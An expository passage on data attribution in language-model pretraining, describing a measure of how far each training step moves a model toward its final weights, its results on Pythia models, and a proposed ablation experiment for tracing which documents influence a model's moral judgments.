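An influence function needs a quantity f, so its results depend on the question that researchers choose. Nishida and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't. They take the final weights of a pretraining run, θ*, as a fixed destination and ask how much closer each training step brings the model to them. If a step changes the weights from θ to θ + Δ, its contribution is

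‖θ* − θ‖² − ‖θ* − θ − Δ‖² = 2Δ · (θ* − θ) − ‖Δ‖²

A step contributes a lot if it points toward the final weights without being too large. Its contribution is negative if it moves the model further from those weights. The researchers divide each step among the documents in it and use saved checkpoints to approximate the weights at every step.

They checked this shortcut by repeating parts of the training of a 70-million-parameter model. The correlation with the exact contributions was 0.62 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. The method also assumes a simpler training algorithm than the one the models' developers used.

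Nishida and colleagues applied the measure to 18 training runs of small and medium-sized Pythia models, with 154 checkpoints each. Early in pretraining, literature was better aligned with the path to the final weights than text about science and computing, but later the order reversed. Toward the end of one run, 8% to 10% of the sampled documents pushed the model away from its final weights.

This supports the idea that a text's effect depends on when a model sees it, as in Tice and colleagues' comparison of early and late documents about AI. But a document can move the weights closer to their final position by teaching spelling or grammar, without affecting any moral judgment. When the researchers instead used a TracIn-style score with particular subjects as targets, the shift from literature to science did not appear consistently.

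Studying a value therefore still requires a target. Researchers could choose a fixed set of moral questions, use the log-odds of the answers as f, and calculate each document's influence on f at many checkpoints. They could then remove the highest-scoring documents, pretrain a small model on the rest, and compare it with a model pretrained after removing the same number of random documents. If only the first model's answers changed, the scores would have identified text that mattered to the value.
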